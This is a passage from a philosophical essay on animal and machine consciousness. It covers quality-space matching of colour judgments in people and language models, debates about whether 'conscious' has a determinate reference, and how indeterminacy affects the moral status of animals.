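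Unity is a better candidate for a difference in kind. If a bird's head contains two conscious perspectives and a human's contains one, no amount of extra detail would turn the bird's arrangement into the human's. The same may be true of experience that comes in disconnected snapshots instead of a stream. These differences in how consciousness is structured would remain even if the two animals perceived and wanted the same things. But unity is very hard to establish. Researchers still disagree about how many subjects there are in a split-brain patient, even though the patient can answer their questions.

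A defender of profiles could reply that different kinds don't have to differ so fundamentally. Deserts and rainforests differ mainly in how much heat and rain they get, yet we say they have different kinds of climate. In that sense, a crow and an octopus surely have different kinds of consciousness if they are conscious at all. But by that standard, a person also has several kinds of consciousness every day, as she goes from being alert to being drowsy to dreaming.

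### Placing an experience among others

Researchers use quality spaces to study questions that a profile doesn't cover, such as whether red looks the same to a crow as it does to us, or the same to any two people. A quality space is a map in which each experience is a point, and more similar experiences lie closer together. On a map of colours, orange lies between red and yellow, and pink lies nearer to red than to green.

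To draw such a map, researchers ask people how different the colours in each pair look, and a computer then arranges the points so that their distances fit the answers as closely as possible. Similarly, one could reconstruct the layout of a country from only a table of distances between its towns, though the result might be upside down or a mirror image. The answers can reflect language as well as experience, since a person might rate two shades as similar partly because she calls them both "green".

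Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, take the idea further. They hope that science can eventually define an experience by its relations to all other experiences, without having to say what it is in itself. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. Each arrow stands for a relation. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C must combine to give an arrow from A to C, and every object must also have an arrow to itself.

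The Yoneda lemma shows that if two objects' arrows to everything else in a category correspond systematically, the objects are "isomorphic", or equivalent within that category. Tsuchiya and Saigo take this as mathematical support for describing experiences through their relations.

The lemma is sound, but what it implies about experience depends on which arrows we include. In one of their examples, the objects are the reds of a sunset, a crayon and a glass of wine, and an arrow between two of them means that their colours are nearly indistinguishable. If all three colours are nearly indistinguishable, the objects count as isomorphic, even though seeing a sunset is very different from seeing a crayon. We could add arrows for other properties, such as brightness and texture, but the lemma gives us no way to determine when we have added enough, or whether experience has some aspect that no arrow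 can represent. The claim that an experience's character consists entirely in its similarities to other experiences therefore needs a separate argument.

In this example, arrows from each experience to the next also don't guarantee an arrow from the first to the last. In a long row of colours from red to yellow, each may be nearly indistinguishable from its neighbour although the two ends look quite different. Tsuchiya and Saigo mention a version of the theory that uses degrees of similarity instead, which is closer to a quality space.

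Another problem with the relational claim is its breadth. If red is nothing more than its relations to all other experiences, then smelling a durian for the first time changes what red is like for a person. A supporter could reply that the change is too small to notice, or that only relations among colours matter, but the second reply means giving up the idea that an experience depends on its relations to all others.

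### Matching two spaces without labels

The usual way to compare two people's quality spaces is to assume that red in one corresponds to red in the other, then check how well the distances between colors agree. But we want to find out whether red does correspond to red, so the alternative is to remove the labels and look for the matching that best preserves the distances.

Suppose Nina has three experiences, A, B and C. A differs from both B and C by 1, and B differs from C by 2. Omar has experiences P, Q and R. Q differs from both P and R by 1, and P differs from R by 2. If we match their experiences in alphabetical order, two of the three distances disagree. But A lies midway between B and C, just as Q does between P and R, so all the distances agree if we match A with Q, B with P and C with R.

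Tess also has three experiences, but each is at a distance of 1 from the other two. However we match them with Nina's, the two experiences of Nina's that are at a distance of 2 will be matched with two of Tess's that are at a distance of 1.

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures how much disagreement remains under the best matching:

GWD = min<sub>Γ</sub> Σ<sub>*i,j,k,l*</sub> (*D<sub>ij</sub>* − *D′<sub>kl</sub>*)² Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> Γ<sub>*jl*</sub>

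Here *D<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between experiences *i* and *j* in the first space, and *D′<sub>kl</sub>* is the distance between *k* and *l* in the second. Γ is the matching, and Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> is the weight of the pairing between *i* and *k*. The weights add up to 1. With three one-to-one pairings, each has a weight of 1/3, so each squared difference is multiplied by 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

The sum includes every pair of experiences in both orders, B with C and C with B. The distance between Nina and Tess is therefore 2 × (2 − 1)² × 1/9 = 2/9, and no other matching gives a smaller value. The distance between Nina and Omar is zero, although the alphabetical matching would give 4/9.

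Nina's case also shows a limit of the method. We could have matched B with R and C with P just as well, because B and C occupy interchangeable places. We can't use the distances to tell which is which, even though B and C differ more than any other pair. Someone who holds that the character of an experience consists entirely in its similarities to other experiences has to hope that real quality spaces are too asymmetrical for this to happen.

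A large set of colours has too many possible matchings to try them all. For 93 colours, there are 93 factorial one-to-one matchings, a number with 145 digits. An algorithm instead starts from hundreds of random matchings, improves each as far as it can and keeps the best, though a better one may exist. The researchers then restore the colour labels and count how many colours were matched with themselves. By chance, about one of the 93 would be.

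### Colour in people and language models

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, applied this method to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom had red-green colour blindness. Participants saw pairs of colours from a set of 93 and rated how different the two colours looked. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and compared these groups. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

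When both groups had typical vision, the algorithm matched 51% of colours with themselves on average, and it placed the right colour among the five most likely matches for 94%. The results were similar for two colour-blind groups, at 57% and 95%. But when the algorithm compared a typical group with a colour-blind one, the figures fell to 3.8% and 11.7%, not far above the 1.1% and 5.4% expected by chance.

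A simple correlation would have made these two groups look fairly similar. In one typical example, their distances had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two groups with typical vision. The matching probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind space, even though its overall shape is similar. A local difference like this can disrupt the whole matching, so a matching rate near chance doesn't mean that colour-blind people experience every colour differently, and they might still see blue as other people do.

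The results for groups with typical vision are weaker evidence about individuals than the paper's title suggests. Two large random samples from the same population contain much the same mix of people, so their averages could agree even if the individuals varied a good deal. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, had people compare 58 colours three at a time. Fitting a separate colour space to each participant significantly improved predictions of that person's other answers, which suggests that individuals differ. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching one person with another would take more than 4,000 judgments from each.

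The method also works on things that have no eyes. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used it on two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4. They gave the models pairs of hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, and asked for ratings of how different the colours were. They also tested two standard formulas for colour difference. One uses RGB, the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, and the other uses LAB, a colour space meant to reflect how colours look to people. These are the results when they compared each with people who had typical colour vision:

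| Compared with typical human vision | Correlation | Colours matched with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 is not necessarily closer to humans than they are to one another, even though its score is far higher than the 51% for two groups of people. It was compared with the average of all 426 people, which is less noisy than an average of 128. GPT-4 could also have picked up the pattern from what people write about colour, without seeing anything. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already shown in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* that language models represent colour words in a way that corresponds significantly to a perceptual colour space.

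Before making these comparisons, Kawakita and colleagues rescaled every set of distances to run from 0 to 1. The method therefore compares the pattern of differences between colours, but not their overall size. Someone to whom all colours looked half as different from one another as they do to other people would still match everyone else perfectly.

### Shared structure without feeling

If a close match in the structure of colour judgments meant that two systems had the same experiences, GPT-4's experience of colour would be more like a typical person's than a colour-blind person's is, which few people would accept. The philosopher Keith Allen objects in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a language model can match the structure of human colour judgments without having any conscious experience of colour.

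The objection doesn't depend on language models. A computer file of the participants' average ratings has exactly the structure the researchers were studying and would match the human group perfectly, but nobody thinks the file sees red. Two copies of the file would match each other just as well. Three villages along a straight road can have the same structure as Nina's three experiences.

In their 2025 paper, Kawakita and colleagues treat a match in overall structure as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not as sufficient, and they mention the language models as a warning against treating it as sufficient. Allen takes them to be testing the stronger hypothesis that people have identical experiences if their experiences have the same overall structure. His objection is a good one against the claim that the character of experience consists entirely of similarities,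 but the researchers don't make that claim in the paper.

One reply is to use the method only on beings that we already have reason to think are conscious. It can then help with an old puzzle, a version of which John Locke described. In Allen's example, a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. If two people had the same colour experiences but attached them to different objects, their similarity judgments would usually differ, because human colour space is asymmetrical. A matching could reveal the swap by pairing one person's red with the other's green. But it couldn't reveal that someone had an entirely different set of colour experiences with the same relations among them, because the difference wouldn't change any of her judgments.

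Another reply is to include more relations. Kawakita and colleagues suggest comparing experiences across the senses, since a musical note may resemble a certain colour but will usually resemble other sounds more. Each added relation makes it harder for two different experiences to have all the same relations to others. This helps answer the objection that colours could be swapped or replaced, but not the one about the computer file, which could store the added relations in a bigger table.

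A better answer to the file is to examine the states inside a system as well as the ratings it produces. Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal representations, and they leave open whether these resemble human ones. We could require the states to have the right relations and to affect what the system does next. The file would fail this test because its numbers don't do anything by themselves. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* recommends category theory as a common language for comparing the structure of experience with physical structure. Someone who thinks consciousness is a functional property could then say that any system with enough of the right causal structure has experiences like ours. A dualist would answer that a zombie has all of that structure but no experience, and the dispute would no longer be about colour.

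Supporters of the relational view could also reply that they mean felt similarity. The numbers in the file represent how similar colours look to people, but the numbers themselves don't look similar to anyone. This answers the examples of the file and the villages along the road. But it assumes that the things being compared are already experiences, so the similarities could at most determine which experience a conscious being has, and would not explain why it has any.

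## Whether "conscious" means "sufficiently like our own states"

Comparing the structure of two beings' experiences makes sense only if both have experiences. On the similarity account, calling a being conscious just means that its states are enough like ours, so for many animals there may be no fact about whether they are conscious. The philosopher David Papineau argues for this view from a physicalist position in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* (2003).

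Papineau thinks every conscious state is a physical state, but we have two ways of thinking about it. We can describe pain from outside, as a kind of brain activity or as something that injury causes. We can also think of it as "that experience" while having it or imagining it. He compares this second way to putting a word in quotation marks, since the thought contains a sample of the experience it is about. However much we know about the brain, the meaning of "that experience" isn't enough for us to work out which brain activity it is. Philosophers call physicalists who accept this "type-B materialists".

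The argument has four steps:

1. People learn what "conscious" means by attending to their own states, such as pains and sights, and forming the idea of "that sort of state".
2. Each of those states has many physical properties at once.
3. Nothing in the idea, or in how people use it, determines which of those properties another being's states must share.
4. So if a being's states share some of the properties and not others, there may be no fact about whether it is conscious.

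Birch (2022) explains in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* why physicalists find it hard to reject the third step. Our beliefs about a thing usually help determine what the word for it refers to. "Platypus" refers to platypuses partly because people believe that platypuses are egg-laying mammals. But people tend to believe that consciousness is something over and above anything physical, and that its whole nature is revealed to the person who has it. Type-B materialists think many of these beliefs are false, so they can't use them to explain how "conscious" comes to refer to a physical property.

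Experts can't settle what "conscious" refers to. Someone with mistaken ideas about arthritis can still refer to it, because she relies on how doctors use the word. Nobody learns what "conscious" means in this way, and textbooks refer readers back to their own experience. The physicalist can still say that people reliably apply "conscious" to their own states and so track some physical property, but they track several at once, which leaves open which one the word refers to.

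### Global broadcasting and the tissue that does it

Suppose scientists agree that global workspace theory is true of humans, so that our experience always occurs together with the broadcasting of information, which Birch calls functional property F. In humans, particular tissue always does the broadcasting, perhaps certain large cells in the prefrontal cortex whose activity spreads across much of the brain. Birch calls this neural property N. Since F and N always occur together in humans, any human report that supports one as the nature of consciousness supports the other equally well.

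Other beings may have F without N. The neocortex, which seems closely involved in human experience, evolved after the ancestors of mammals split from those of other living animals, so probably only mammals have N. F may be much more common. Dehaene has written that he wouldn't be surprised if all mammals, and probably many birds and fish, had evolved a workspace.

Suppose that crows and octopuses broadcast information globally using tissue quite unlike ours. Suppose also that engineers have built a robot that does this with silicon chips, and that a thermostat doesn't do it at all.

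| Being | Has F | Has N | Conscious, if the word refers to F | Conscious, if the word refers to N | Conscious, if nothing determines which |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crow | Yes | No | Yes | No | No fact |
| Octopus | Yes | No | Yes | No | No fact |
| Robot | Yes | No | Yes | No | No fact |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |

The last column counts "It is conscious" as definitely true if it is true whichever property the word refers to, definitely false if it is false either way, and neither otherwise. A biologist could learn everything about how a crow's brain works without changing the crow's row, because no fact about crows would settle which property "conscious" refers to.

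Papineau compares this to an example about an Arctic people's word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like the oil from whales. The old word applied to the new product if it referred to anything with the right look and use, but not if it referred to a substance with a certain chemistry or origin. People's past use of the word need not have settled which it meant, since they had met only one kind of oil. Someone who knew all about both liquids and still asked whether the new one was *really* whale oil would be looking for a property that doesn't exist.

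Most people feel that pain is different. They can know how the robot is organised and what it is made of, and still want to know whether it feels pain. Papineau thinks this is because they are thinking as dualists without realising it. When we think "that experience", our thought contains the experience or an image of it. A description of brain cells contains neither, so it seems to leave the pain out. We then imagine an extra property that the robot must either have or lack.

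The familiar objection is that the robot must feel either something or nothing. Papineau replies that how things are for the robot is not vague, but that it is unsettled whether its way of being is "sufficiently like our own" to count as conscious. This is puzzling, because if things feel any way at all to the robot, it is conscious by the usual definition. Papineau answers that "something it is like" has no sharper boundary than "conscious", and that cats, slugs, plants and stones all have their own "modes of being". But a stone's mode of being is just how the stone is, which doesn't imply that it feels anything. So his claim that nothing is vague for the robot can mean only that the robot is in some definite state. That is consistent, but it leaves open whether the robot feels pain.

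### Why asking the robot does not help

Scientists could not settle whether pain is F or N by finding a being with F but not N and asking it whether it feels anything, because they would have to know what pain is before they could interpret the answer. Papineau imagines a double of a human being, organised exactly as she is but made of silicon. If someone pricks the double with a pin, it says that it is in pain, but its organisation guarantees that it will say so whether pain is F or N. If pain is N, the double is using the word "pain" for some other state of its own.

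The same difficulty would arise for a human whose pain mechanisms surgeons had replaced with silicon parts that did the same job. Papineau thinks we can trust other people's reports of pain because their brains are like ours in all the relevant ways, so their word "pain" refers to whatever ours does. If pain in men and in women turned out to involve different arrangements of neurons that performed the same computations, he says, women could still trust one another's reports of pain, but they couldn't rule out that men were referring to something else.

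Experiments can still eliminate many candidates. Patients who take morphine sometimes say they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them, so any property that disappears along with the distress can't be what pain is. But experiments on humans can't separate properties that always occur together in humans. This leaves more than two candidates, because we can describe the same brain by its chemistry, its cells or its computations, and each description gives a different one.

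Other candidates for what "conscious" refers to depend on a being's history. Some physicalists think that having an experience is a matter of representing something, and that what a state represents depends partly on past contact with the world. Papineau asks us to imagine an exact physical duplicate of a person that formed by chance in a swamp and has no past. The duplicate is conscious if the word refers only to what goes on inside the body, but not if it refers to a property that includes the right history. So there might be no fact about whether even a cell-for-cell copy of a human is conscious. A being has to qualify under every candidate to be a clear case of consciousness, so each new candidate makes that harder.

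### "That sort of neighbourhood"

Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Birch describes an example from Carruthers's book *Human and Animal Minds*, in which a man sometimes calls a place "that sort of neighbourhood". Every neighbourhood he says this about is well off and has few guns, and in his part of the world the two always go together. In another country, they don't always go together. Which neighbourhoods there are "that sort"?

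We could show him rich areas full of guns and poor areas without any, and see which he applies the phrase to. If he applied it only to the rich areas, he would evidently be responding to wealth. Even if nobody ever showed him these places, there might be a fact about what he would say, and that might be enough to determine what the phrase refers to.

According to Carruthers, "conscious" works like his phrase, but we can't test it in the same way. We would have to present an octopus's mental state to a person from the inside and let her judge whether it was "that sort of state". Carruthers argues that there is no fact about what she would judge. The test is certainly hard to specify. If we gave her an octopus's nervous system, she would lose the human concept we wanted her to apply, and if she kept her own brain, she would not be judging an octopus's state. He concludes that there is no fact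 about whether the mental states of non-human animals are conscious.

Papineau thinks the main difficulty is choosing between a function and the tissue that performs it, whereas Carruthers thinks it is deciding how specifically to describe the function. A crow might have a global workspace without having the specifically human kind, so even a physicalist who was sure that consciousness is a functional property would have to say which functional property it is.

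### Block's harder problem

Papineau thinks no experiment can determine whether F or N is consciousness, but he doesn't conclude from this alone that there is no fact about it, since some facts may be beyond anyone's reach. He relies instead on his account of how "conscious" gets its meaning. Block, in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), also thinks we have no way of finding out, but he denies that this means there is no fact.

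Block's main example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. He supposes that Data's thoughts, sensations and behaviour are causally related in all the ways that common sense recognises in humans, but that Data is physically quite different from us. Block says that real animals such as octopuses raise the same issue in a more complicated form, because they also function differently from us.

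Data's likeness to us is some reason to think he is conscious, but further discoveries could weaken that reason. If the state that makes him cry out turned out to be of the same physical kind as the unfelt brain state that regulates the human pituitary gland, we would have less reason to think he was in pain. Block rules this out by stipulating that Data's mechanisms share nothing with ours that a toaster doesn't share too. Block also holds that being made of different materials isn't enough reason to deny that Data is conscious. So we have no good ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and we can't even describe what such a ground would be.

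Block considers whether we could test Data against laws that govern human experience. In humans, the strength of a sensation grows as a power of the strength of the stimulus. If the power were one half, a light four times as strong would look twice as bright. Suppose Data's responses didn't follow this law. That would count against his being conscious only if the law applied to consciousness in general and not just to human nervous tissue. To find out whether it does, we would already need to know whether beings like Data are conscious. Block allows that this ignorance might be temporary, because we might one day understand human consciousness well enough to learn about other creatures from it.

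He thinks physicalists can still accept that there is a fact about whether Data is conscious. Consciousness might be the functional organisation that Data shares with us, or it might be an either-or property, such as having our mechanism or Data's. But he doubts that we could have good reason to believe either. We accept that water is H<sub>2</sub>O because this helps explain many things, including why ice floats. An either-or definition doesn't help in this way. Water molecules form a lattice when water freezes, but molten glass hardens without forming one, so scientists explain the two processes separately instead of defining freezing as "forming a lattice or hardening without one". An either-or theory of consciousness would explain as little as that definition.

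Papineau and the philosopher Hartry Field objected to Block that the question about Data is merely indeterminate, like the one about whale oil. Block replies that we can settle the whale oil question by choosing our words. If we coin "oily stuff" for anything that looks and works like the oil, the petroleum product is oily stuff, and nothing remains to argue about. But if we decide that "conscious" covers only beings with mechanisms like ours, which excludes Data, we can still ask whether his states feel the way ours do.

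This reply shows that the question doesn't seem to be about words, but Papineau can explain why. If any physical description of an experience seems to leave the experience out, the question will still seem open whatever we decide, even if no fact answers it. Block is right that our ignorance alone doesn't show that there is no fact. But he doesn't explain what makes "feels the way ours do" refer to one of the properties we might share with Data rather than another, which is the step Papineau's argument challenges.

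### Whether successful predictions favour one property

Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, responds to that challenge by proposing that a concept refers to whatever property explains why people succeed when they use the concept to make predictions. Someone who sees sugar dissolve in one clear, drinkable liquid expects it to dissolve in the next, and she is right because both liquids are H<sub>2</sub>O. "Water" can therefore refer to H<sub>2</sub>O even if she has never heard of molecules.

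Birch applies this to the man and his neighbourhoods. Suppose the man says, "It's that sort of neighbourhood, so someone will soon pick up the litter," and he is usually right. If wealth explains why he is right and the scarcity of guns doesn't, "that sort of neighbourhood" refers to wealth.

We make similar predictions about consciousness. If a woman consciously sees a face, she will probably remember seeing it later, but she probably won't if she perceives it unconsciously. People who have had colour experiences can usually imagine colours. If F explained why these predictions succeed and N did not, "conscious" would refer to F.

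Birch replies that F and N explain them equally well. In a human brain, F is what N does. We can say that the woman remembers the face because her brain broadcast the information to her memory systems, or because activity in certain cells of her cortex affected the cells that store memories, and we are describing the same events. Wealth and the scarcity of guns, by contrast, are separate things, so one can get the litter picked up while the other has no effect.

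To separate F from N, we would need successful predictions about beings that have only F, such as "this crow consciously saw where the food went, so it will remember". The crow may well remember, but this is a successful prediction about *consciousness* only if the crow was conscious, which is what we were trying to find out.

A defender of F could reply that the functional explanation is better even for humans, because it leaves out irrelevant detail. If different cells had carried the same information to the same systems, the woman would still have remembered the face. But N does better on other predictions. Shea mentions our everyday knowledge that codeine relieves pain. Codeine acts on the chemistry of nerve cells, so it would do nothing for a robot that had F but no nerve cells. So which property his principle favours seems to depend on which predictions we count.

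This reply would require experiments to show more than Shea claims they can. He mainly aims to show that science can discover whether experience ever occurs without broadcasting. If the two always occur together, he says, it is "not a straightforwardly empirical matter" whether experience is the broadcasting or the mechanism that carries it out.

His principle is more useful against Carruthers, as Birch points out. Of the many functional properties that humans have, one probably includes just enough detail to explain how experience is connected with memory and imagination. If so, we could choose among the functional candidates, but we would still have to choose between that property and N.

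Leonard Dung, who helped propose the ten-dimensional profiles of animal consciousness, thinks ordinary beliefs can do more to determine what "conscious" refers to than Papineau and Birch allow. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, reports Dung's suggestion that our concept includes some truths about function, for example, that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it. Dung adds that the concept includes the idea that consciousness is usually either present or absent, so the concept should refer to a property that is usually one or the other.

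Kammerer answers with a story about identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves to him as Bob and never appear together. His belief that Bob is one man doesn't make "Bob" refer to just one of the twins. Similarly, F and N might each be definitely present or absent in almost every animal, and it could still be unsettled whether "conscious" refers to F or to N.

Most beliefs about function fit F and N equally well, and the rest conflict with one another. Many people find it obvious that if the people of China communicated so as to carry out the functions of a single brain, the nation as a whole would feel nothing, which favours N. Many also find it obvious that a woman would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with chips that did the same work, which favours F. Philosophers disagree about which intuition is stronger, and one person's decision to keep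 one and give up the other can't determine what a shared word means.

### How dualists avoid the problem

Dualists accept the ordinary beliefs that type-B materialists reject. If consciousness is a non-physical property whose nature we know from our own case, then "conscious" refers to that property, and F and N only accompany it in humans. We then don't need to ask which physical property the word refers to. Russellian monists can say something similar. They hold that physics describes only what matter does, and that consciousness, or something from which it arises, is part of what matter is in itself.

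Both must give reasons to think such a property exists and explain how anyone could find out which animals have it. If an octopus would behave the same way with or without experience, we can't find out by watching it whether it has any. Papineau also argues that physical events have complete physical causes, so a non-physical pain would have no effects. It would never make anyone cry out, and we know of nothing else in nature that has causes but no effects. Russellian monists must also explain how the inner natures of countless particles combine into the experience of one animal. Birch notes that if they define an animal's consciousness as whatever our first-person judgments track, they face the choice between F and N again.

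Some physicalists can avoid the problem too. The philosopher David Lewis held that a word such as "pain" gets its meaning from a functional role. On a view like his, "conscious" might have two meanings, one for the role and one for the brain state that fills it in humans. Each meaning would give a definite answer about the octopus, and we would only have to say which one we intended. But someone who defines consciousness by its role must deny that zombies are conceivable, since a being with all our functions would be conscious by definition.

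### How many animals are affected

If the similarity account is right, a crow with F is a borderline case of consciousness, and broadcasting information more widely would bring it no closer to being a clear case, because it would still lack N. The same is true of an octopus that learned to talk about its inner life. Borderline baldness is different, since enough extra hair would make a man with thinning hair clearly not bald.

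Birch calls indeterminacy mild when it comes from blurred edges and radical when it is between F and N, because the two kinds affect such different numbers of animals. The neocortex probably evolved through stages at which it was unclear whether an animal had one, but every living mammal clearly does. Even if the edge of N is blurred, there may be hardly any living species on it. The choice between F and N affects every animal that has F without N. These might include most birds, reptiles and fish, along with octopuses and many insects, and so a large majority of the animals that anyone seriously suspects of being conscious.

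The exact number depends on how we describe N. Birch leaves it open whether all mammals share N. If N includes features that only human brains have, other mammals are affected too. *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of Papineau's 2002 book, reports that he includes cats and thinks even an omniscient God couldn't say whether a cat is conscious. If we instead describe the human mechanism more loosely, as broadcasting by living nerve cells, crows and octopuses have it too, and only the robot doesn't. All these descriptions are true of humans, so someone who accepts the argument needs a reason to exclude any of them.

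Research on animals could still answer some questions. If biologists showed that an insect had none of the properties that "conscious" might refer to, including F and N, it would follow that the insect isn't conscious. But if N is confined to mammals and remains a candidate for what "conscious" refers to, no discovery about a crow could show that it is conscious.

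## Moral status if consciousness has no sharp or special boundary

If there is no fact about whether a crow is conscious, there may also be no fact about how much its interests matter. Birch reaches this conclusion by considering two candidates for what consciousness is: the broadcasting of information, and the mammalian tissue that does it. He doesn't assume that only conscious beings have moral status, since some people think that plants, fetuses or permanently unconscious patients have it too.

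### The higher priority principle

Birch starts from what he calls the higher priority principle. On this principle, interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. Suppose doctors discover that a patient they thought permanently unconscious is sometimes conscious. Her interest in food and water then deserves more priority than it seemed to before. The principle doesn't specify how much more. Unconscious beings may have no interests that matter, or their interests may matter less.

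He chose the word "register" to deal with some awkward cases. Representing things as good or bad isn't enough without consciousness. Larger sums of money seem to motivate people more strongly even when the amounts appear too briefly to be seen consciously, and a simple learning algorithm also represents some outcomes as better than others. Consciousness isn't enough either, since an animal whose only experience was of slight brightness would not seem to deserve extra priority for it. Yet Chalmers's Vulcan, a conscious being to whom nothing feels good or bad, does seem to deserve extra priority.

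Birch's solution is that experience matters morally when it lets a being register how well its interests are being met. The Vulcan consciously notices that its project has failed. Animals that can't reflect on their goals register success and failure through pleasure and pain. The animal that experiences only brightness has no experience of success or failure.

His argument runs as follows:

1. The higher priority principle is true.
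2. Many animals other than mammals represent things as good or bad for them, so whether their interests register in experience depends on whether these representations are conscious.
3. Nothing determines whether "conscious" refers to N, which these animals lack, or to F, which many of them have.
4. So for many of these animals, there is no fact about whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

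An experiment on pygmy octopuses illustrates the second premise. A researcher injected the animals with acid, and they groomed the injured spot until she gave them a local anaesthetic. They later avoided the chamber where she had injured them and preferred one they had been in while the anaesthetic was working. The octopuses evidently treated the injury as bad, but the experiment leaves open whether they felt it.

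### Four ways to decide when there is no fact

People may have to choose between animals even when there is no fact about what they owe each one. Birch therefore separates what we objectively owe an animal from what we ought to decide in practice. Even if what we owe is indeterminate, a further principle might settle what we ought to decide, and he considers four such principles.

Suppose a flooded barn contains one pig and ten hens, and a farmer has time to save either the pig or the hens. The pig is definitely conscious, but there is no fact about whether the hens are. If they are conscious, each has as much at stake as the pig.

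| Principle | How the farmer should treat the hens | Whom she saves |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | As conscious or as unconscious, whichever she likes, as long as she is consistent afterwards | The hens if she treats them as conscious, and presumably the pig if not |
| Equal treatment | Exactly as if they were conscious | The hens |
| Absolute priority | As if they were conscious, but definitely conscious animals always come first | The pig, however many hens there are |
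| Extra weight | As if they were conscious, but definitely conscious animals count for more | The hens, unless one pig counts for more than ten hens |

Free choice adapts a proposal by the philosopher Robert Williams, who thinks a person may do anything that isn't definitely wrong. If the farmer treats hens as unconscious today, she should later treat fish, insects and robots that have only F in the same way. Williams admits that living by such an arbitrary decision may cause "queasiness". Birch thinks that word is too weak, because the farmer's decision about the hens would affect every later conflict between a mammal and any other animal that might be conscious. He would find the principle more acceptable if borderline cases were rare.

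He illustrates the problem with an imagined species of bird that evolves the ability to think about its own experience and about ethics. The birds learn their word for consciousness from their own minds, as we did from ours. Nothing determines whether their word refers to F or to the bird tissue that performs F. Under the free-choice principle, a bird could decide that only beings with bird tissue are conscious, and then give humans no more priority than unconscious machines. The bird's reasoning is acceptable if our reasoning about hens is.

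Birch thinks that when we don't know whether an animal can suffer, there is a strong case for protecting it from practices that might cause it extreme suffering. Equal treatment extends this precaution to borderline cases of consciousness, but Birch objects that it ignores the difference between a definite obligation and an indefinite one. If we could save only one of two animals from torture, and only one of them was definitely conscious, we should plausibly save that one.

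The other two principles account for this difference, but they put the pig ahead of the hens only because its brain contains the same kind of tissue as ours. The birds could put parrots ahead of people for the same reason. The extra-weight principle also requires a number, and it's hard to see how anyone could decide whether a pig should count for three hens or thirty.

Equal treatment seems to me the wrong one to discard.

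The bird example weakens the case against equal treatment. When a case is indefinite because of something about the animal, such as a half-evolved workspace, definite obligations plausibly come first. But the hens are an indefinite case only because humans learned the word "conscious" from human brains. A hen who could think about the question would consider herself a clear case and the farmer a doubtful one. If humans and birds both adopted equal treatment, each would protect the other. However, we would also have to protect any robot with F, and perhaps much simpler machines if F is a very general property.

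Birch doesn't use these difficulties as an argument against physicalism, because rejecting a view for its bleak consequences would be wishful thinking. He thinks they may give us a reason to hope that some other view is true, though other views may face problems just as bad.

### Whether the boundary would matter if it were sharp

Birch assumes that it matters a great deal whether a being is conscious. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee (not the Andrew Lee who defends degrees of consciousness) questions this in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012). His view, deflationary pluralism, is that consciousness belongs to a family of similar properties that are all about equally significant. Consciousness could still be important, but a being that definitely lacked it could have some other state that was just as significant.

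These relatives could be of several kinds:

- A property might have a slightly different boundary. Suppose that lobsters only just count as conscious, and that another community uses a similar word that only just excludes them. Common sense suggests that these people are missing something important when they boil lobsters. A pluralist could say that their line is as good as ours.
- A property might belong to the same brain at another level of description, either more abstract or more detailed.
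- A property might belong only to aliens. Suppose that human consciousness is a way of combining information through neurons that fire in step. An alien without neurons could combine information by some other means. It would not be conscious, but it would have a state that did similar work.

On this view, the question whether a lobster is conscious may be empty. Geoffrey Lee means that the question can have an answer, but the answer wouldn't show where any important line lies. Similarly, a surveyor might find that a hill is one foot too low to count officially as a mountain, but this reveals no important difference between the hill and a slightly higher one. So even if "conscious" definitely referred to N, and we found that crows definitely lacked N, we might learn little of importance.

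Geoffrey Lee questions the reply that the alien is conscious after all because consciousness is a broad functional property that all these beings share. He doubts that any suitable property is broad enough. A human baby and Commander Data each resemble a human adult, but in different ways. The only organisation that all three share might be so abstract that a bumblebee or a smartphone has it too.

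### Judging significance from outside

Geoffrey Lee argues for pluralism in these steps:

1. If physicalism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. We can't discover the nature of this property by attending to our own experience.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on its nature, and perhaps also on its physical surroundings.
4. So we can judge the significance of consciousness better by studying it from outside than by attending to it from within.
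5. From outside, consciousness looks no more significant than its relatives.
6. So if physicalism is true, we have reason to accept deflationary pluralism.

He calls this a bottom-up approach because it means starting with what consciousness is and then asking how significant it is. Someone taking a top-down approach starts with the conviction that consciousness is enormously significant, and infers that whatever physical property it turns out to be is enormously significant too.

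To support the fifth step, Geoffrey Lee imagines a Martian scientist who has no experiences but knows every physical fact about humans and aliens. She could describe a human brain in abstract terms that apply to many other minds, or in detailed terms that explain more about that brain. Lee doubts that there is a best way to balance breadth against detail, so he doesn't expect her to find one level of description that is better than the rest. He also doesn't expect her to think that conscious states explain much more about humans than their counterparts explain about aliens.

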